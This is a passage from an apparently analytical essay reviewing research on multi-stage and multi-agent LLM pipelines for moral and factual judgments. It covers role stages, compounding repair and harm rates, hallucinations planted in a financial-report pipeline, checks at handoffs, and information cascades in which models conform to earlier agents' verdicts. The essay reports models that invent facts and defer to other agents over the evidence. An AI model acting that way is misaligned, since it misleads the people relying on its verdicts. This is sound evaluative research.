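Yamani and colleagues conclude that the agents had higher recall, 81% versus 75%. But these figures include every generated requirement that matched the reference list, even when several matched the same item. If each item counts only once, each method found 14 of the 21.

The agents produced 16 relevant requirements that were missing from both the interviews and the single prompt's lists, while the single prompt produced 5 that the interviews and the agents' lists lacked. The agents' extra requirements for the sign-language app included a plan for responding to incidents, a way for users to opt out, and features for people with different cognitive and sensory abilities. The agents' lists were only slightly longer (28 items against 24, and 25 against 21), so length alone doesn't explain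 the gain.

This is still weak evidence that the advocate's role helps. Another model split the outputs into separate requirements, the first author checked the result, and the researchers themselves judged which extras were relevant. Each method ran once per project, and the whole advantage came from one of the two projects. The advocate also had a wording checker and several chances to revise, which the single prompt didn't have. Asking the same model "What is missing?" twice might have produced the same extras.

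Both methods missed some items that only the project's researcher was likely to know, such as the requirement for signed consent forms from the people in the training videos and the rule to ignore expressions that mean different things in different Arabic dialects. The agents supplied precise details that the single prompt lacked, such as a 72-hour limit for answering appeals. A number like this may be a sensible suggestion, but it isn't a finding about the project.

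### Three roles on a very small model

The same question arises in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025), which tests a pipeline that looks more like the nurse's. It splits the response to a computer failure into three calls. The first diagnoses the cause, the second uses that diagnosis to plan a remedy, and the third assesses the remedy's risks. The single-call version asks for all three at once. Both versions use TinyLlama, a model with about 1 billion parameters. All the trials used one scenario, in which a login service starts failing after an update. The correct response is to go back to the previous version, 2.3.0, and check the database connections.

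Over about 116 trials each, the pipeline averaged 0.692 for decision quality and the single call 0.403. The score combines validity (*V*), specificity (*S*) and correctness (*C*):

$$Q = 0.4V + 0.3S + 0.3C$$

| | Validity | Specificity | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.403 |
| Three calls | 1.000 | 0.557 | 0.417 | 0.692 |

Both versions got full marks for validity, so the entire difference comes from specificity and correctness. A program scored specificity by searching for details such as version numbers and command names. It scored correctness by counting how many words an action shared with a nine-word solution. "Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" and "Never rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" each share four of the nine words, so both get 0.5. "Return to the previous version" is right but gets 0.25, because it shares only the word "to".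 The measure therefore rewards a specific answer twice, in the specificity score and again in the correctness score.

The prompts add to the problem. The remedy prompt asks for version numbers, which the program then checks for, while the single prompt asks only for specific commands. The printed prompt for the risk call contains the number 2.3.0, but the one for the single call doesn't. All 116 pipeline runs got the same score, although the settings allowed the wording to vary and the single call's scores did vary. Drammeh presents this as reliability, but a fixed template somewhere in the output would also produce identical scores.

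Nobody checked whether the risks were real or well judged, so the study doesn't show how useful a risk role is. At most, it suggests that a very small model follows three short prompts better than one long one. Current models have much less trouble with long prompts, and moral verdicts can't be scored by matching a version number.

### Risk and benefit as briefs

A model asked for risks will find some. If the nurse's patient had stopped taking a vitamin tablet, the model would probably still write a paragraph about the risks, perhaps as long and as serious as the one about the heart medicine. A measurement of risk has to be able to come out at zero, so the output of this stage is more like a lawyer's brief, which makes the best case for one side and is useful as long as the reader knows that.

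In the invented pipeline, the roles also determined which side each reply supported. The risk reply covered only the risks of silence, and the benefit reply only the benefits of silence. It would have been just as reasonable to ask about the risks and benefits of telling. A risk stage might then have written, "If she tells, he may stop letting her in, and nobody will be checking on him at all," and the more alarming text would have supported keeping the secret. A fairer task would ask each stage about both options, which would make some overlap obvious. The patient's trust is a benefit of silence and its loss is a risk of telling, but the synthesis stage should count them as one consideration.

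To make a risk stage more like a measurement, a designer can ask how likely and how serious each harm is, allow "no significant risk" as an answer, and test how often the stage gives that answer on harmless cases. In the nurse's case, an accurate answer would be that the risk depends on the medicine, which the case does not name.

A benefit role may help in medicine. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) tested models on medical ethics and found most of them weakest on beneficence, the duty to do what is best for the patient, because they often put autonomy or fairness first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, scored 0.60 on beneficence and 0.74 on justice. A stage devoted to the patient's good might bring in considerations that such a model tends to leave out. But a role can't supply medical knowledge that the model lacks, and training on medical data improved these scores. *Simulating Ethics*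 (2025) makes the partisanship of roles more explicit. In its prototype, each member of a panel argues from a different ethical theory, so readers at least know that each contribution is one side's argument.

### Where do the precedents come from?

A precedent role is different because its output could in principle be evidence. But the invented reply only stated a rule about confidentiality and mentioned no actual nurse, patient or outcome. The rule came from the model's training data, and a single prompt could have produced it just as well.

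A model asked for actual cases may make them up. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Opposing lawyers had looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. Few moral precedents have a public record to search, so an invented story about a nurse in a similar position would be much harder to catch.

Retrieved precedents come from a store of real decisions. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had models find similar past cases, mark which ones applied, and decide accordingly. They compared this with giving the models written rules, using five groups: three Reddit communities deciding which comments to remove and two groups of people rating how toxic posts were. In four of the five, models using precedents agreed with the group's own judgments 21–33 points more than models using rules. The gains depended on having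 the chosen precedents directly determine the decision.

These precedents showed how the same group had judged similar comments, which its written rules didn't fully capture. For the nurse, the equivalent would be a file of her employer's past decisions about confidentiality. The file would help a model predict what the employer would decide, but that decision would be the right one only if the past decisions were good.

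Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated the influence of a precedent's outcome from that of its facts. They took 65 requests for refunds, repairs and the like that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and added three very similar past cases to each. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. In the same test, the change raised the approval rates of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna by 11 to 28 points. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable tendency to follow the recorded decisions.

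The facts of past cases had the opposite effect, even in the models that ignored recorded decisions. One guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek denied the refund six times out of six when the request appeared beside unlabeled cases of a cancelled stay or no water at all. It approved the refund every time when the other cases had weaker claims, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. In all six Claude and GPT models, approval was 13 to 41 points lower beside past cases with strong claims than beside those with weak ones.

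A precedent stage could do the same to the nurse's case. If it retrieves cases in which patients secretly stopped cancer treatment, one missed medicine may look too minor to justify telling the daughter. Yao and colleagues chose close calls and near-copies, which probably makes the effects larger than usual. But flipping the decisions still moved DeepSeek by 16 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. People are also most likely to consult a precedent on a close call.

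*Case Repositories* (2023) describes casuistry, in which theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries examined the circumstances of each case instead of strictly applying a theory. Later scholars rejected it partly because it could be manipulative. Yao and colleagues' results partly support that worry, since whoever picks the cases can shift the verdict without stating anything false. Casuistry's defenders reply that people can often agree on a case when they can't agree on a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a plan to guide models with a repository of such cases, but nobody had yet used the repository to train or align a model.

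### Weighing claims of unequal quality

The synthesis stage in the nurse pipeline receives three short, confidently worded paragraphs. One depends on an invented heart medicine, another predicts how the patient will feel, and the last states a rule without a source. Their wording doesn't show which deserves more weight. A prompt could require each stage to mark every claim as stated in the case, generally known or assumed. The heart medicine would then be much easier to discount, because it would be marked as assumed.

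A warning may not be enough, though. When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria should decide, the influence of those decisions fell from 39 points to 22. When they told it not to rely on past decisions at all, the influence was still 29 points. These results come from one model with thinking turned off, and some larger models needed no warning. Still, it is safer to keep a doubtful claim out of the last prompt than to include it with a warning.

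A role adds information when its output contains something true and relevant that the synthesis stage would otherwise lack. This can be a retrieved decision or a consideration the model would not have thought of, like some of the additional ones the ethics advocate raised. If the output only restates part of the case at greater length, the role adds only emphasis. That can still improve a verdict, but a reminder in a single prompt would take less compute.

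An experiment could tell the two apart. A researcher would keep the heading "Risk" but replace the risk stage's reply with a sentence copied from the case, "An elderly patient has stopped taking one of his medicines," repeated until it was as long as the original reply. If the verdicts changed as much as they did with the original reply, the risk role would have added only emphasis.

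## Do errors build up from one stage to the next?

The invented heart medicine passed from the risk stage into the verdict. A later stage could have caught this mistake, but it could also have replaced something correct with an error. Whether a longer pipeline ends with more or fewer mistakes depends on how often each happens.

### Repair and harm

Suppose a pipeline has a provisional verdict after every stage, and a share *c* of these verdicts is right. The next stage turns right verdicts into wrong ones at rate *h* (harm) and wrong verdicts into right ones at rate *r* (repair). The new share of right verdicts is

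$$c_{\text{next}} = c(1-h) + (1-c)\,r$$

Take 100 cases, with 80 right so far and a harm rate of 5%. The next stage spoils 4 of the 80. With a repair rate of 10% it corrects 2 of the other 20, which leaves 78 right. With a repair rate of 30% it corrects 6, which leaves 82. If the rates stay the same, the two pipelines keep moving apart:

| Repair rate | Start | One more stage | Two more | Three more | Limit |
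|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The limit is *r*/(*r* + *h*), the accuracy at which a stage spoils as many verdicts as it corrects. It doesn't depend on the pipeline's starting accuracy. More stages raise accuracy if the pipeline starts below the limit and lower it if it starts above. Extra stages are therefore risky for a model that is already accurate. If 95% of its verdicts are right, it has 19 right verdicts for every wrong one, so the repair rate *r* has to be more than 19 times the harm rate *h* for another stage to help.

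This fits the results of Self-Correct, in which a model revises its own answer. Self-Correct lowered accuracy on ETHICS but helped two models on Scruples, where first answers were mostly wrong. If its first answers on ETHICS were about as accurate as the direct prompt's, the later calls must have changed at least one right answer in seven to a wrong one, and more if they also corrected some wrong answers.

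In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation for a model that answers the same question repeatedly, seeing its previous answer each time. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for eight models, the newest from 2024, on eight tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. When they raised or lowered the starting accuracy, each model still ended up at the same accuracy.

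A pipeline is less regular, because each stage has a different task and so has its own repair and harm rates. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) splits each rate in two. The repair rate depends on how often a checker notices a mistake and how often it then fixes it. The harm rate depends on how often it flags a correct step and how often it then damages that step while trying to fix it. For example, a checker that notices 60% of mistakes and fixes half of those has a repair rate of 30%.

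The repair and harm rates may also change from stage to stage. Early stages presumably fix the easiest mistakes, so the repair rate should fall. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that models, including reasoning models, were less likely to get part of a long answer right if they had got more of the earlier parts wrong. This could be partly because hard problems cause mistakes throughout an answer. But if one mistake also leads to another, a pipeline that makes mistakes early will have a higher harm rate than one that doesn't.

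### Why multiplying the accuracies misleads

People who build pipelines often estimate reliability by multiplying the accuracies of the steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this method to calculate that a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete only 36.6% of 100-step tasks correctly. By the same method, four stages that are each 80% accurate would give the right verdict 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random on a yes-or-no question.

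The rule assumes that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right, an assumption that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states explicitly. In the repair-and-harm model, this means a repair rate of zero. That is reasonable for a long calculation, where one wrong number usually makes the result wrong. A moral verdict can more easily be right despite a bad stage. For example, if the nurse ought to tell the daughter anyway, a risk stage that exaggerates the danger doesn't make the verdict wrong.

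In MoralCoT, the 2022 pipeline about breaking rules, InstructGPT's accuracies on the questions about purpose, harm and benefit were 40%, 54% and 50%. Multiplying them gives 11%, but 66% of its verdicts were right. Giving the same verdict every time would have been almost as accurate, and the verdicts may have depended very little on the earlier answers. Still, the example shows that the product can be far off when the last stage doesn't need every earlier answer.

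The rule also assumes that steps fail independently. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) disputes this for language models, because when a model misreads something early, the steps that depend on it tend to fail together. If four stages were each right 80% of the time and always failed on the same cases, all four would be right 80% of the time instead of 41%.

### What a later stage cannot recover

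Suppose the nurse's case has an extra sentence: the patient's doctor confirmed last week that he can make his own decisions. At the risk stage, the model misses this and writes, "He lacks the mental capacity to judge the danger of stopping." The precedent stage relies on that text and adds, "When a patient lacks capacity, nurses normally inform the relative who manages his care." The synthesis stage concludes that the nurse should tell the daughter.

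If the last call sees only the handoffs, using a better model for it won't help. The replies are consistent with one another, and none of them mentions the doctor. A careful model might request evidence about his capacity, but it could not work out what the doctor found.

This is an example of the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If someone writes a summary using only a document, the summary can't contain more information about a question than the document did, and it may contain less. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to handoffs. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* the full case and *M* the messages that agents write from it, then

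$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the case could write the same messages and then answer from them, so the best possible reader of the case can't do worse than the best possible reader of the messages.

The inequality is about the best possible reader. No model reads that well, so one that gets lost in a long case might do better with a good summary. The inequality also doesn't rule out a stage adding information by looking something up or asking the patient. And it gives no reason to reject a pipeline whose last call sees both the original case and the handoffs.

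Tran and Kiela tested how much this matters by giving single calls and pipelines the same limit on reasoning tokens. Answering each question required linking several facts, and the models were Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. With 1,000 tokens, single calls averaged 41.8% and sequential pipelines 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6% and 38.7%. Pipelines scored higher at the lowest limit, 100 tokens, but neither design produced useful reasoning there.

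The loss may come from how the pipeline divided the work rather than the number of calls. When four roles each received the whole question and another call combined their replies, the average with 10,000 tokens was 42.3%, almost the same as the single call's.

On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72 right only with the sequential pipeline and 124 right only with the single call. In 23 of those 124, the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer. The model considered more possibilities with the pipeline than with the single call, but was also more likely to drop the right one.

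Tran and Kiela also damaged the questions to see when a pipeline would help. With Qwen3, the sequential pipeline did better than a single call when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones. When they only added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single call still did better, though by a smaller margin. Irrelevant details like the neighbour's dog and the broken boiler are therefore a weak reason to split the nurse's case into stages.

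Leaving the original problem out of later prompts can greatly reduce performance. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40.5 percentage points where later stages lacked it. On a set of mathematics problems, adding filler text instead of the problem recovered none of the loss, so prompt length did not explain it. Changing the instruction for one stage moved the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points.

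The problem is worse when no stage starts with the whole case. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose one of four candidates. Each copy received some private evidence, along with shared evidence that favored the wrong candidate. With all the evidence in one prompt, the model chose correctly 92.5% of the time. When the five copies discussed the choice, they were right 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy mentioned all its private evidence in only 6% of the cases. The model is small and the task is artificial, but a designer who hides the patient's wishes from the risk stage to prevent a halo effect also relies on the handoffs to recombine the facts.

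### Planner, Executor, Critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured repair and harm directly. In a three-stage pipeline, a Planner proposes an answer, an Executor solves the problem with the Planner's answer in view, and a Critic reviews both. All three see the question and each gives its own answer, so readers can see at which stage a right answer became wrong. The multiple-choice tests covered exam questions (AGIEval), questions about Python programs (PythonIO) and logic problems (LogiQA).

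Barrak compared simple pipelines, in which each stage just passes on its answer, with structured, "accountable" ones, which check each output and pass it on in a fixed format. The main finding is that simple pipelines lower performance and structured handoffs improve it. The table shows the results when the same model filled all three roles. The first-stage scores combine all the structured pipelines that began with that model.

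| Test | Model | Alone | Simple pipeline | Structured: first stage | Structured: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | GPT-4o | 43.7% | 57.4% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| AGIEval | Claude | 58.2% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| AGIEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| PythonIO | GPT-4o | 69.3% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| PythonIO | Claude | 53.5% | 61.4% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| PythonIO | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
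| LogiQA | GPT-4o | 67.5% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| LogiQA | Claude | 79.5% | 79.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| LogiQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |

Simple pipelines did not generally make a model less accurate. GPT-4o scored higher in a simple pipeline than alone on all three tests. Claude scored higher on AGIEval and PythonIO and almost the same on LogiQA. Only Gemini, the strongest model, lost accuracy, by about 1 point on AGIEval and 3 on LogiQA, and its PythonIO score did not change. A simple GPT-4o pipeline looks harmful only when compared with a better model working alone.

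The evidence for structured handoffs is also weaker than it seems. The most impressive gain is Claude's on PythonIO, from 61.4% with the simple pipeline to 97.6% with the structured one. But the structured pipeline's first stage, which comes before any handoff, was already right 96.1% of the time. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else, such as the prompt, the room for reasoning or how a program read the answers. Later stages made a large difference in only one of the nine rows, where they raised GPT-4o from 59.5% to 77.2% on AGIEval. In the other eight, they added about 3 points at most.

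Barrak's repair and harm rates need recalculating before they can go into the model. Claude's repair rate as Executor, for instance, is 10.01%. This is a share of all the cases Claude handled, including those where there was nothing to repair. The rates are supposed to cover all three tests, but they give whole numbers of cases only with the totals for AGIEval (10.01% is 79 of 789), so they apparently come from that test alone. These are the rates as shares of the wrong and right answers that each stage received, over all eight combinations of models:

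| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) |

On these exam questions, accuracy rose from 82.1% after the Planner to 86.4% after the Executor and 89.2% after the Critic, so errors became less common with each later stage. The 89.2% figure equals the average of the final scores Barrak published, which supports the recalculation.

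A moral pipeline would probably do worse, for two reasons. First, five of the eight combinations mixed models, so a stronger model often received a weaker one's mistakes. Claude made 79 of the Executors' 101 repairs, and one of the three Planners it followed was GPT-4o, which got 40% of its answers wrong. A pipeline like the nurse's would probably use one model for every stage. Second, a model can check an exam answer by solving the problem again, which may be why it so rarely abandoned a right one. The harm rate here was about 1% per stage, compared with probably at least 14% for Self-Correct on ETHICS over as many as three revisions.

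### Does extra computation explain the gains?

Barrak's structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and were sometimes eight to ten times slower. GPT-4o working alone typically replied in less than a second, so it can't have written much reasoning first. Some of the pipelines' gain may therefore come simply from generating more reasoning.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked how often this is the explanation by reanalysing nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from a single model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model answered several times and combined its answers. Most of those 53 advantages were small enough to have been chance.

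These figures don't show how common the problem is, because six of the nine studies were designed to question such systems. The other 70 comparisons don't prove that communication helped, because the repeated answers may still have used less computation. But the figures do show that a pipeline's lead over one quick answer is poor evidence that its stages help. That lead mostly disappeared in Tran and Kiela's tests, which limited both designs to the same number of reasoning tokens.

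### Planted errors in a financial report

Repair rates also depend on what an error looks like when a later stage sees it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false numbers in a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into prose, and a Reviewer checks the result for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

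In one example, Boeing's costs are $63.1 billion, but the altered text gives $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs have risen by 8.3%, the Writer describes "significant cost headwinds", and the Reviewer praises the sound reasoning. Nobody after the Researcher can look at the filing. In the nurse's pipeline, the claim that the patient lacks capacity would similarly become a rule about such patients and then a verdict.

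Singh and Pawar had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims after each stage, without giving it access to the filings. They also ran a program that compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Singh and Pawar interpret the fall as a sign that each rewrite hides the error better. That is plausible, but some errors may also have dropped out of the text, leaving nothing for GPT-4o or the program to find. In a later run that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, about 39% of the planted errors were missing from the final report.

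Better models found more errors in the Researcher's text, up to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. They nearly always noticed false percentages, which often looked absurd, but missed more of the false dollar amounts. A dollar figure that is wrong by 13% can be believable for a company the size of Boeing. A mistake in a moral judgment can also be believable, such as the claim that an elderly patient who has stopped taking his medicine lacks capacity.

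The last experiment compared having no checks, one check at the end, and a check at every handoff. The checks used the program with the reference figures.

| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

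Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their final check could only detect errors, while the checks at handoffs also told the next agent the correct figure. A check that can't change the report will leave about as many errors in it as no check at all. A fairer comparison would let the final check send the report back for correction. Early checks might still work better, because a correction at the end must also fix everything that the false figure led to, including the 8.3% and the headwinds.

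The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught only 76.9%. The later checks missed nearly all the errors that the first one missed. If the checks had missed errors independently, 10.6% of errors would have got past all three, rather than 23.1%. Adding a different check would therefore be more useful than repeating the same one.

The lower quality rating is partly due to how the reports were rated. The rater judged only whether a report was consistent, without knowing the true figures, so a consistent report about a false number could score well. But some reports were also left with gaps, because in about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the false figure without putting in the correct one.

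### When later agents can see the question

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that unsupported claims became less common along a chain of models. Two or three models wrote in turn about subjects such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, each revising what came before. In chains of three, the average hallucination score (from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported claims) fell from 0.422 for the first response to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

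Two differences from the financial pipeline probably explain much of the contrast. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier responses, and the questions were about general knowledge, so a later model could recognise a mistake from its own training. If Boeing's filing was missing, no model could know the company's true costs from training.

Part of the improvement is due to which model went in which position. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama 3 70B third, because their average scores are identical to those for the first and third positions. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 when it went first. So somewhat more than half of the improvement remains when the same model is in first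 and last place.

The other complication is that the chain got rid of some unsupported claims by deleting them, which improves the hallucination score whether or not the claims were useful. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one response to the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. It also spoiled or needlessly removed 3.8% that had been true. In the nurse's case, a later stage might replace the whole risk reply with "stopping a medicine can sometimes be dangerous". That would remove the invented heart medicine, but also the sensible point that the daughter can't watch for symptoms she knows nothing about.

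### Asking back at a handoff

A stage that receives a doubtful claim could ask about it instead of accepting or deleting it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a small add-on for this, called AgentAsk. It reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say. They based it on a study of 824 logs from systems with several agents, which found four kinds of error at handoffs. Each would look like this in the nurse's pipeline:

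| Error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | 36.8% | The risk stage writes that he lacks capacity. |
| Missing content | 29.1% | The risk stage leaves out the doctor's finding. |
| Unclear reference | 27.3% | "She should decide" could mean the nurse or the daughter. |
| Task beyond the agent's ability | 6.8% | A stage has to estimate the danger of stopping an unnamed medicine. |

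Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing systems that ran on GPT-4o mini. Average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, scores rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but some of that gain might come from GPT-5 giving useful hints to a weaker model. When GPT-4o mini asked the questions itself, one system's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 93.3% to 94.6%, compared with 94.9% with AgentAsk and 95.1% with GPT-5. AgentAsk added 8% to the time taken on these problems, and GPT-5 added 29%.

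One question resolved 82.5% of the cases of missing content, but only 49.5% of those where the task was beyond the agent. This makes sense, because asking helps only when the answer is available. If the synthesis stage asks where the case says that the patient lacks capacity, the risk stage can reread the case and find the doctor's note. But no stage has the information to say which medicine he stopped taking, so that question has to go to the nurse, since another call might just produce another invented medicine.

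### When no document can settle the premise

All these studies had a correct answer or a set of reference facts. Some claims in a moral pipeline can be checked in a similar way. The case itself settles what the doctor found, and a professional code can settle what nurses are supposed to do about confidentiality. But if the precedent stage produces the claim "A serious danger to a patient outweighs his wish for secrecy," finding that sentence in a code would show only that the profession accepts it, not that the profession is right.

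The repair and harm rates then lose their plain meaning, because counting the premises a stage corrected requires first deciding which ones were wrong. Researchers can use the majority's verdict as the label, as the moral benchmarks do, but "repair" then means moving toward the majority and "harm" means moving away from it. On a case that divides people almost evenly, a stage could have a high harm rate just because it tends to side with the slightly smaller group.

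Checks at handoffs also work differently for moral premises. The program in the financial pipeline compared numbers with known figures, but a model checking a moral premise can compare it only with its own view. If the same model wrote the premise, it will probably agree. If a different model disagrees, that shows the premise is contestable, but not which model is wrong. A checker that could rewrite premises would also decide the moral question before the synthesis stage, and a reader who saw only the final answer wouldn't know.

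The check would be safer if it marked such a premise as a moral assumption and left it in place. The pipeline could then run the synthesis stage twice, once with the premise and once with its opposite. If the nurse should keep the secret either way, the disagreement doesn't matter to this case. If the verdict changes, the person using the pipeline needs to see the premise and decide whether to accept it. The check can also test for inconsistency, for example by changing the patient's age from elderly to 30 to see whether the model still accepts the premise.

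It can be hard to tell which claims are moral. "He lacks capacity" sounds like a medical finding, but it also depends on how well someone must understand a danger before others should respect his choice. The original synthesis reply, "The danger is serious enough for the exception to apply," also mixes medical fact with moral judgment. Once somebody found out which medicine he had stopped taking, a doctor could say how dangerous that was, but whether it was serious enough to justify breaking his confidence would still be a matter of judgment.

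## Does the order of the stages decide the verdict?

An early verdict can pass from stage to stage, as the false figure for Boeing's costs did in the financial reports, even if it rests on no false fact. If each stage receives the earlier verdicts and is influenced by them, whichever stage happens to go first may determine the final verdict.

### How two early answers can settle the rest

Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose several agents must say, in turn, whether it is dangerous for the nurse's patient to stop his medicine. Each agent has read a different page of his medical notes, and each page points to the right answer 70% of the time. The agents hear the earlier answers but can't see the other pages, and when the evidence is tied, they go by their own page.

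The first agent simply reports what its page suggests. If the second agent's page points the same way, it gives the same answer. If not, the evidence is tied at one page each, so it goes by its own page and disagrees. The first two answers therefore match whenever the two pages do:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

Suppose both said "dangerous" and the third agent's page suggests "safe". The evidence is now two pages to one, which makes "dangerous" 70% likely, so the third agent says "dangerous" too. It would have said so whatever its page suggested, so its answer tells the fourth agent nothing. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and everyone after them follows. The share of these runs that are wrong is

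$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.58} \approx 0.16$$

In the other 42% of runs, the first two answers cancel out and the third and fourth agents start again with the same odds. Nearly every long line ends in a cascade, and about 16% of cascades are wrong, whether there are ten agents or a thousand. A majority vote based on 25 separate pages would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Following is the best bet for each agent, but the group does worse because agents pass on their answers without sharing their pages.

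*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on problems much like this one. Each model got its own clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how accurate the clue and the decisions were. When the evidence was tied, the models followed their own clue 61% of the time in an investment task (clue accuracy 70%), 54% in a medical task (66.7%), and 40% in a legal task (55%).

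Real models may therefore fall into a cascade more easily than the agents in the example. If the second agent copies the first agent's answer in 39% of ties, the first two answers match in 74% of runs, and 23% of those matching pairs are wrong. Some cascades would also break, because the models don't always follow the evidence. When the evidence favored one investment by a single clue, the models chose that investment 85% of the time.

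On legal questions, the models gave the advisers' decisions about one and a half times the ideal weight and their own clue too little. This is a bad sign for moral cases, where the evidence for a verdict is often weak. But the accuracy of the clues changed along with the subject, so something about legal questions may explain the result.

A pipeline also differs from the example because its stages usually all read the same case. An earlier verdict therefore adds little information that a later stage couldn't get from the case, so there is less reason to follow that verdict.

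### The same debaters in parallel and in sequence

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the parallel and sequential protocols on their 1,000 contested Reddit posts. For the parallel protocol, the table shows the share of all posts on which two models agreed immediately and the share on which each model later changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
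| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

When Claude's and GPT's first verdicts on a post differed, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT about 9%. GPT had initially blamed only the other party on about 80% of posts, far more often than Claude or Gemini. Because GPT rarely changed its verdict, the final verdicts in its debates were similar to its own first ones.

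In the sequential protocol, where the second model reads the first verdict before answering, GPT was easily swayed. When Claude went first, GPT agreed with it in the first round on nearly 90% of posts. When GPT went first, Claude agreed on only about 40%, well below the 66% on which they agreed without seeing each other's verdicts. Seeing GPT's answer seems to have made Claude more likely to give a different one.

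To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which every possible verdict *v* gets a score:

$$s(v) = b(v) + \alpha\,\text{own}(v) + \gamma_{\text{prev}}\,n_{\text{prev}}(v) + \gamma_{\text{within}}\,n_{\text{within}}(v)$$

A higher score makes the verdict more likely. The term *b* covers the model's general preference for that verdict and the features of the post. The term own(*v*) is 1 if the model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia, or sticking to one's verdict. The two counts are the number of times other agents have given the verdict in previous rounds and in the current round. Their weights measure conformity, or following others. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

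| Model | Inertia | Conformity to previous rounds | Conformity within the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
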